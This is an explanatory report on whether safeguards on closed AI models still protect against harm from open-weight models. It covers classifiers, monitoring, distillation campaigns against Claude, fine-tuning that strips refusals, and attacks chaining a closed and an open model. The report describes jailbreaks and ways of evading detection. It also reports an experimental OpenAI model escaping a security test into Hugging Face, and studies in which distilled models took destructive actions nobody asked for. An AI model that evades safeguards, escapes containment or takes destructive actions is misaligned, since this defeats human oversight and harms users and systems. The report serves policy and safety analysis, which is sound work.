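# Whether safeguards on closed AI models protect against harm from open-weight models, and how attacks can chain several models

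## Closed models, open-weight models and the safeguards each can carry

A closed AI model runs only on computers controlled by its developer or a host the developer has authorised, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the trained numbers that turn a request into an answer, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are closed. Most leading open-weight families, including Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM, come from Chinese companies. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the strongest closed ones by only several months.

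Laboratories guard their closed models with refusals, filters, monitoring and bans. Suppose a laboratory blocks a request for help with a cyberattack, and eight months later a model that answers the same request becomes available to download. The block may have given defenders eight months to repair the weakness. It may have achieved less if the attacker was content to wait, or more if the attacker never learned to run a downloaded model.

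In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company believed the order was issued because officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model around its safeguards, that got Fable 5 to point out a few minor software flaws. Anthropic (2026) later gave the same task to other models. Kimi K2.7, from an open-weight family, found the same flaws, and every model in the test could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and the flaws were easy ones, so the test does not show that open-weight models could also do the harder work that Fable 5's safeguards were built to stop.

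### Degrees of openness

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several levels of access to AI models, from closed to open. At the most closed level, no outsider can use the model. Next come chat applications, then programming interfaces (APIs), through which a customer's own software sends requests. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a smaller set of chosen data. Open-weight models follow, and at the most open level developers also publish the training data and code.

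Only that far end is open source in the strict sense, though people use the phrase loosely for any downloadable model. Many open-weight models also come with licence conditions. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) describes licences that forbid certain uses or require large companies to sign a separate agreement, and notes that courts have tested little of this. A licence may deter a company that takes legal advice, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from running a copy on their own machine.

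A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never recall them. Fine-tuning through an interface can override a closed model's safeguards too, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM. However, the closed model's developer still controls the machine on which the fine-tuning runs.

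### The layers around a closed model

In refusal training, the developer trains the model further until it declines harmful requests. The developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never acquires the knowledge. The effects of both measures are stored in the weights, so any copy of the weights includes them. All of a closed model's other safeguards depend on the developer running the model.

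Classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort requests into four classes: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual-use work (work that both attackers and professional testers do), low-risk dual-use work, and clearly benign tasks. The company sets the threshold so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The requests blocked by this caution are mostly harmless, and Anthropic calls them a "safety margin", which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Flagged requests are not always refused. In biology, Anthropic passes requests on dual-use subjects such as virology to a weaker model, Opus 5. A developer can also publish classifiers alongside a model's weights, and Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) consider this valuable in *Open Technical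 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. But because these safeguards are not part of the model itself, anyone who runs it can trivially switch them off.

A classifier can miss a harmful project that has been split into harmless-looking requests. Monitoring across requests is meant to catch such projects, but it requires records. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customers' data for Fable 5, partly so that its staff can study jailbreaks and shut them down. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes what the company's investigators found between December 2025 and August 2026. The offenders ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propaganda groups, and in one case the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more harmful. These findings cover only the misuse Anthropic caught,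 and nobody outside the company can say how much it missed.

When a developer finds misuse through monitoring, it can ban the account. One use of identity checks is to make it harder for the banned person to open another. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that requires some users to provide a government-issued photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, when they try to use certain capabilities.

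A developer that can verify who its users are can also loosen safeguards for those it trusts. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access: the ordinary model, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and a more permissive version for specialised work such as authorised break-in tests. OpenAI trained the preview of that last version mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. The publisher of an open-weight model can't vary safeguards by user in this way, because novices, professional teams and hostile states all get the same release.

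The last layer is the ability to withdraw a model after release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month from the sharing platform Hugging Face. The platform could remove the files, which would deter casual users, but existing copies would still work.

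Tse and colleagues say that safety training is the only one of these measures that still applies once the weights are public, and it is a weak one. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested.

Open models also affect what a closed model's safeguards need to block. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding a software vulnerability only if other widely available models cannot find it. Its draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks works the same way. In one example, an imagined jailbreak leads a model to Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have counted as severe in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw. It scores zero today because every scanner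 detects the flaw, even though the model's behaviour is the same in both cases. On this reasoning, each capable open release leaves fewer things worth blocking. The exception is the prohibited uses, which Anthropic means to block whatever other models can do.

### Five routes from closed to open

An open-weight model can come to match a guarded one in several ways, and what it inherits differs from one to the next.

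The laboratory may publish a model's weights itself, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, its first open-weight language models since 2019. This is the only route on which the laboratory chooses what to release and can test it first, including in versions that its own staff have fine-tuned to be harmful. It can also release a model in stages. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

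Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can be done with the permission of the teacher's developer or covertly, against the terms of service. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that covert distillation on an industrial scale can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American models, though not level with them.

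Another developer may also catch up using its own data, methods and chips. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall interviews Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who doubts that restrictions on American developers would keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere.

People also fine-tune open-weight models, or merge two or more by combining their weights, and put the results back online. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted roughly 7,000 models on Hugging Face that had been fine-tuned explicitly to lack safeguards. Once a skilled team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, users without that skill can download and misuse it.

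Finally, a closed model's weights can leak or be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A theft would give the model, with its full capabilities, to people with no reputation to protect.

None of these routes preserves the classifiers, monitoring, identity checks or ability to withdraw access. The routes differ in what happens to refusal training and in what the closed model's developer can still do.

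| Route | Refusal training of the closed model | What its developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own open release | Present at download, removable | Choose what to publish, test it, release in stages |
| Distillation | Not copied directly; depends on the outputs used and on the student's developer | Detect and ban accounts while they collect outputs |
| Independent development | Absent; the new developer adds its own or does not | Nothing |
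| Fine-tunes and merges of open models | Whatever the parent model had, often weakened or stripped | Little; hosting platforms can remove copies |
| Leaked or stolen weights | Present at first, removable | Secure the weights beforehand |

People often allege that one model is "derived from" another, and how well anyone can check depends on how the model was derived. A fine-tuned or stolen copy starts from the original's weights, so comparing the two models' weights can provide evidence. Researchers are developing such tests of "model heritage", along with fingerprints that a developer plants in a model in advance, but later modification can defeat some of these techniques. Distillation is harder to check because the student need not share any weights with the teacher. Investigators can compare the two models' answers, but a resemblance may be accidental, since text written by closed models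 is now all over the web and any developer may train on it unintentionally. Records of who sent the teacher which requests are better evidence, but the accuser holds them. A developer can also combine distillation with a great deal of original work, so some models can't be clearly classified as copied or independent.

According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), the closed laboratories making these allegations also stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight models, and critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks warn of regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that entrench the largest companies. The allegations may still be true, but what the laboratories stand to gain is a reason to ask for the records.

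### What open weights are good for

There is a strong case for publishing model weights. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. Developers can adapt one to a language or trade that the large laboratories neglect, without paying for training that costs hundreds of millions of dollars at the frontier. Some safety research, particularly on a model's internal workings, requires access to the weights. A provider or government also cannot switch off a downloaded copy, whereas every Fable 5 customer lost access in June 2026. Safeguards on closed models can also fail the people they should protect. When an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test that summer and infiltrated Hugging Face, the platform's investigators first tried commercial American models. Those models refused to analyse some of the malicious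 code, so the investigators used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He disagrees with advocates of open-weight models about those with dangerous capabilities, and doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where an attack might take little time to prepare while a defence takes years.

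### Two separate questions

Whether a closed model's safeguards still protect anyone once open-weight models of similar ability exist depends on timing and marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. The question arises even if every attacker uses only one model.

Models that are safe on their own may not be safe together. An attacker might use a strong closed model for the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task, which it has no reason to refuse, and a weaker open-weight model with its refusals removed for the openly harmful parts. Testing each model separately would miss this risk, because the closed model would answer only harmless questions and the open-weight model would be too weak to do the whole task.

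## What distillation passes on and what it leaves behind

To distil a closed model (the teacher) into another model (the student), a developer writes or collects many requests and sends them to the teacher. The developer discards answers that are wrong or unwanted and fine-tunes the student on the rest. During this training, the student predicts the teacher's answer to each request one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more likely. With enough examples, the student begins to answer new requests much as the teacher would.

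Distillation used to mean something narrower. In the method Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible outputs. As the researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, outsiders can't do this with a closed model, because its API gives them only the text and not the information they would need.

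The text can still teach a great deal. When a closed model repairs a program, the transcript may include the files it opened, the commands it ran, the errors it got and what it tried next. A student model trained on thousands of such transcripts learns how to work through a problem as well as the answers. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), a developer can target specific skills by choosing which questions to ask and how many. Companies also openly distill their own models. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions.

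A teacher model can also grade a student model's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used Claude as the scorer, having it mark answers against a rubric. A student trained this way learns from Claude's judgement without copying its text. Lambert's definition of distillation in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* includes such uses, since it covers a stronger model supplying answers, preferences or checks throughout a student's training.

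A student model can't learn to imitate a closed model's classifiers, because they don't write any of the answers it trains on. When a classifier blocks a request, the student's developer gets one fewer training example. Banning an account stops it from collecting more answers but doesn't affect those already saved.

If a developer sends harmful requests to the teacher model and keeps its refusals in the training data, the student will learn to refuse similar requests. But a developer who wants a better programmer has little reason to ask about weapons, and will probably discard any refusals as failed answers. A developer can also use the teacher's answers to train the student to avoid topics the developer chooses. DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, and Anthropic thinks this was probably meant to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations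 away from censored topics.

In February 2026, Anthropic said distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. By September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) stated flatly that the safeguards do not transfer. The later claim is true of every safeguard that runs on Anthropic's own servers, but the earlier wording is more accurate for refusals.

### The campaigns against Claude

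Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services, which resell access and spread the traffic over many accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. A single request could look harmless, but the campaigns were detectable because variations on one request, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

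Anthropic attributed each campaign to a laboratory "with high confidence". It relied on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases on other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

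According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic gave two US senators a letter on 10 June accusing operators linked to Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory, of extracting Claude's responses between 22 April and 5 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* puts the total at nearly 29 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July and had accused seven laboratories in all.

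| Laboratory (models) | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.AI, also known as Zhipu (GLM) | None | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | None | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
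| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| SenseTime | None | No count given |

These counts are a rough guide to how much any student model learned. They can't be added together, because they cover different periods and Alibaba's June figure overlaps with its September one. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its model-training systems, which is valuable help from a closed model but isn't distillation. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

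Some of the copying would not appear in such counts. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries between Claude and its users. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company, and that service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Lambert estimated how much the February campaigns helped the laboratories. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. By comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens. He concluded that the data could meaningfully improve a model but was probably not crucial to the laboratories' progress.

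Lambert gave two reasons for caution. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, so turning the data into a better model is itself a research problem. The best models also now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model must learn from its own attempts, and Claude's answers can't replace those attempts. Both reasons still apply to the later campaigns, but the amounts of data have changed. On Lambert's assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens if Alibaba had kept them all for training.

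### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused the company of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into Kimi K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether there had been enough time for this.

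*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes posts by Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. Xian pointed out that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. Other critics called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and noted that a model's output is not copyrighted. The copyright point bears on whether Moonshot stole anything, but not on whether it trained on Fable 5's answers.

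Xian's count leaves out the time customers had been using Fable 5 before the US government's order, which eWeek dates to 12 June. A developer can also add distilled data late, by fine-tuning a model after its long initial training. So although Fable 5 can't have been the foundation of Kimi K3, Moonshot could have used some of Fable 5's answers in the final stages of training.

The public evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs is much stronger than the evidence that it trained on Fable 5's. Anthropic's September findings describe Moonshot collecting Claude's answers and reasoning traces on a large scale, but the forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Anthropic's weaker Opus models. Anthropic said that only one of the misuse cases it presented, a distillation case, involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. The only attempt to distill Fable that it described was by Z.AI.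 Anthropic chose which cases to present, so the lack of a Moonshot case involving Fable doesn't show that Moonshot never distilled it.

### Whether the teacher's safeguards limit the student

If a closed model refuses to write advanced attacks, its answers will contain few examples of them for a student model to learn from. The safeguards might then protect against harm from both models. People now cite Kimi K3's results on hacking tests as the main evidence for this idea.

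In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, jointly assessed Kimi K3. They used ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In each task, the model tries to build a working attack on a given flaw, and the benchmark records how far it gets. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model at hacking, scored 24.4%. The most serious result is the ability to run any code the attacker likes on the target. The US models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none.

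The institutes had switched off the safeguards around the US models, so the comparison is of the models' capabilities. A member of the public using the US models would have encountered those safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced attack requests, so the data would contain few answers to them. Kimi K3 could then match the best Western models on ordinary benchmarks but lack their deeper skill at exploiting flaws. Moonshot has not let outsiders inspect its training data, and the test results do not establish this hypothesis. They show that the US models had skills their safeguards normally hide, but Kimi K3 could have lacked those skills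 for several other reasons.

The best evidence that safeguards can hinder distillation concerns Z.AI. Before releasing GLM-5.3, the company turned public records of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises and set out to collect a stronger model's solutions. It tried Fable first, but Anthropic reports that Fable's safeguards degraded the results until Z.AI gave up. Z.AI's staff then switched to the leading model of another US company, with Claude Opus 4.6 mainly grading the answers. They chose these models expressly because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. Fable's safeguards limited what Z.AI could learn from Fable, but what it could learn overall depended on the least guarded model that was capable enough to distill. Moonshot could also have switched models, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's classifiers alone account for Kimi K3's weakness.

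An ordinary lag behind closed models would also produce a low score. The Decoder notes that the British institute AISI had earlier put open models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. AISI warned that its findings did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the best closed models had just pulled ahead, any open-weight model released in July would have scored well below them, whatever its training data contained.

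Other tests suggest that Kimi K3 struggles with long tasks. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found that the model did well on short exercises, including several that involved browser exploitation and memory corruption. It was also the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. On open-ended research into real targets, it made progress but never reached a verified result. Irregular attributed the gap less to basic security knowledge than to the ability to keep a long operation coherent and recover from setbacks. The government institutes found a similar pattern on a cyber range, where Kimi K3 completed a 32-step network attack once in ten attempts and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

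Kimi K3 seems to have a good deal of knowledge, which it ought to be short of if blocked answers were the cause. A modified version of the hypothesis could still hold, because Anthropic's classifiers would also block long transcripts of complete attacks, and a student model might need those to learn persistence. But reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts can also teach persistence, and Chinese laboratories have less computing power for it.

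The strongest evidence for the hypothesis is the contrast between Kimi K3's general scores and its hacking scores. But Lambert's February article suggests a reason to doubt that contrast, which is that Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks in a way that makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are. A better test would compare Kimi K3 with the US models on long, difficult tasks that no classifier blocks, such as large programming projects. If the gap were much smaller on those tasks than on hacking, blocked answers would be a more convincing explanation.

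Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later Moonshot model, has since caught up with a closed model from June 2026 on some tests, which fits a delay of several months. This is little evidence about blocked answers unless the improvement extends to exploit development.

Even a teacher that never gave a dangerous answer could produce a more dangerous student. Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. It attributes this to distillation capturing general reasoning, which improves performance on nearly every task. Blocking dangerous answers may therefore protect less well against the student than against the teacher, especially if someone later fine-tunes the student towards a harmful skill. The finding also counts against The Decoder's hypothesis, since it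 implies that Kimi K3 should have gained some hacking ability from harmless answers alone.

### Exact reasoning and summaries

Many closed models produce a reasoning trace before they answer, and their developers hide the trace or show customers only a summary. A full trace is attractive training data because it includes steps that the answer leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers copying reasoning one of the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. Alibaba's campaign sought Claude's traces, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar effort, begun in July 2026, against OpenAI's models.

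For *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, giving some a teacher's exact reasoning traces and others high-level summaries. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that students given the exact traces did better after fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats this as a safety matter because skill at defending computers carries over to attacking them. The company also has a commercial reason to keep its traces from competitors.

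The less effective kind of training data can still improve a student model substantially. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, on the outputs and reasoning summaries that customers of the closed model GPT-5.6 Luna can see. The student's success rate rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, a benchmark of long tasks that involve operating apps, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

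To find out what the summaries contributed, Kopiczko and colleagues also used an open-weight teacher. Training on the teacher's actions alone raised Qwen3-4B's score on AppWorld from 7% to 18%, and adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. The student reasoned in its own style but acted like the teacher. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because exact traces may be the best training material even though a student can learn a great deal without them.

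Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually test defences right after distillation, although a real attacker would keep training the student. In their experiments, simple methods using data that current APIs readily provide improved the student's reasoning as much as methods that extract the full hidden traces.

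This is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's finding. The amount of reinforcement learning may explain the difference, since OpenAI used only a little, and a student model that gets more of it can learn on its own some of the steps the summaries omit. If that is right, hiding the traces hinders a large laboratory less than a small group that can't afford much further training.

### Habits that survive filtering

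The student's developer decides which answers to keep but doesn't fully control what the student learns. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, to serve as a teacher that deleted files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. They then had the teacher write 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files or producing reports, for which deletion was never appropriate.

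Next they discarded every plan that contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "wipe", or that named a destructive tool. They trained a student on the remaining plans, starting from the same original model as the teacher. They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which deletion was possible but nobody had asked for it. The student's first action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

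Some of that increase did not come from the teacher's habit. Dang and colleagues trained a comparison teacher on the same tasks in the same format, with a reversible action in place of each destructive one. Its students still chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. The training had taught them to commit to one action immediately, and sometimes that action was destructive.

The researchers therefore built a second test that let the student investigate before acting and ran its commands in a simulated system. The biased teacher's students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, against 11.2% for the comparison students and 6.4% for the original model.

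The effect varied widely. In the first test, three repetitions with different random seeds gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, so the average of 35.5% poorly predicts how any one student will behave. In a more realistic test on a working command line, a student with a different bad habit showed it on only 2 of 26 tasks, and the researchers do not base their conclusions on that result. Students also mostly followed explicit instructions. When the request forbade destruction, nearly every group of students destroyed something in 3% of trials or fewer, though one group reached 14.1%.

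Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the habit. They had a second model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. It removed one plan out of 1,200, and the students' habit did not weaken. The first filter may have helped pass on the habit by changing the mix of tasks, since it removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, even though each remaining plan was harmless. But with larger models it removed much less, and the students still picked up the habit.

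It is uncertain how far this applies to the campaigns against Claude. Earlier research found hidden transfer mainly where teacher and student started from the same model, but a laboratory that distils Claude starts from its own model. When Dang and colleagues passed the habit from Llama to a Qwen model, its average rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, though in one of the three repetitions the rate fell below where it started.

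*Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) reports clearer transfer between model families. The teacher had learned to favour gambles and sometimes made excuses for them, and students from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families acquired the same tendency. It could transfer even when the training examples contained no rule to break. However, those students trained on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers, so they may simply have copied the style of argument in the training text.

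Distillation can also pass on a cautious habit. When Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to prefer reversible actions, its students took the reversible action in 82.7% of trials on tasks that called for deletion, compared with 1.0% for the original model. The researchers had not filtered reversible actions out of the training data, so the students may simply have imitated them. A student could pick up a teacher's refusals in the same way if its developer left them in the data. Neither study tested whether a student still learns to refuse when the developer removes them.

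## How safeguards fare once model weights are public

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the model's refusals usually come with them. How long they last depends on what refusal training changed. A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training comes later, is far shorter and leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier team's description of such late training as a "wrapper" around the model's capabilities. An attacker who fine-tunes the model to comply therefore only has to undo its refusals, without teaching it biology or programming.

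Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning a model on a small number of harmful examples undid its safety training, and even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened it. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own paperwork may therefore unintentionally make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Refusals can also hide how dangerous a model would be without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3 models of different sizes. With safeguards in place, the models' effective dangerous capabilities stayed about the same as size increased, because the larger models knew more but also refused more. With the safeguards removed, the larger models answered dangerous questions more accurately. A developer that tests only the version it plans to release would see almost none of that increase.

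Even without tampering, a model's refusals may depend on how someone words a request. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American institute CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, as an attacker could. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that had an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten of the ExploitBench tasks, which have no stated malicious purpose, GLM-5.2, like Kimi K3, went ahead without refusing.

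In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did and less often than other Chinese models. The US models had their developers' classifiers switched on, while GLM-5.2 had no such protection. The comparison is fair here because an attacker can choose between the same options. But CAISI used only prompts and did not modify the weights, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

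### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out what a capable attacker could turn them into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker with skilled staff, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, using the same reinforcement learning software OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

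The researchers trained one version of the model by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking.

The researchers mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse. The fine-tuned model beat it by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four more tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the two models did about equally well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss stayed below o3 on average and found that it fell well short of human experts at spotting errors in laboratory protocols. But the fine-tuned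 version scored higher than the experts on a set of long-form questions about biological threats, where the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer.

The team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best in biology, though some differences were within the margin of error. On the SecureBio tests it beat DeepSeek's model, which also had a browser, by about three to five points. The researchers therefore accepted that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not think it would significantly advance the frontier. They had not given the other models the same hostile fine-tuning, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

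Fine-tuning for hacking achieved much less. The original model had never refused OpenAI's hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Every version scored below o3, and on the simulated networks every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Most of the failures came from mistakes such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach too soon, which had little to do with hacking knowledge. In biology, the gains had come mainly from removing refusals and training the model to use a browser. Most of the effect of the hostile fine-tuning therefore depended on knowledge that the model already had or could look up.

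A real attacker might do better than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that further pretraining on the biology text OpenAI had filtered out might have helped. Still, in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing hostile fine-tuning before release.

### A baseline that moves

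OpenAI could find the comparison with o3 reassuring because it had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. By then OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the company could build more capable systems than o3. The argument from o3 did not depend on the existence of other open-weight models.

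The comparison with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen is an argument about marginal risk. If attackers can already download a model nearly as good as gpt-oss, publishing gpt-oss gives them little. The argument therefore depends on the release date. None of those three models existed a year earlier, and publishing the same weights then, with the same test scores, would have helped attackers much more.

This reasoning can also justify one release after another. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points higher on some dangerous task than the best one before it. Each developer can truthfully say its own model adds little, but after ten releases the best model anyone can download scores 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the accumulated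 gains call for a different release threshold. They would also set that threshold lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, and judge each model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of it.

The 2025 results are weak evidence about the models attackers can download now. By July 2026, CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a much later OpenAI model than o3. A developer could now cite GLM-5.2 to argue that its own release adds little risk, but that baseline is partly a guess unless someone has tested how dangerous GLM-5.2 becomes after hostile fine-tuning.

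### Making refusals harder to remove

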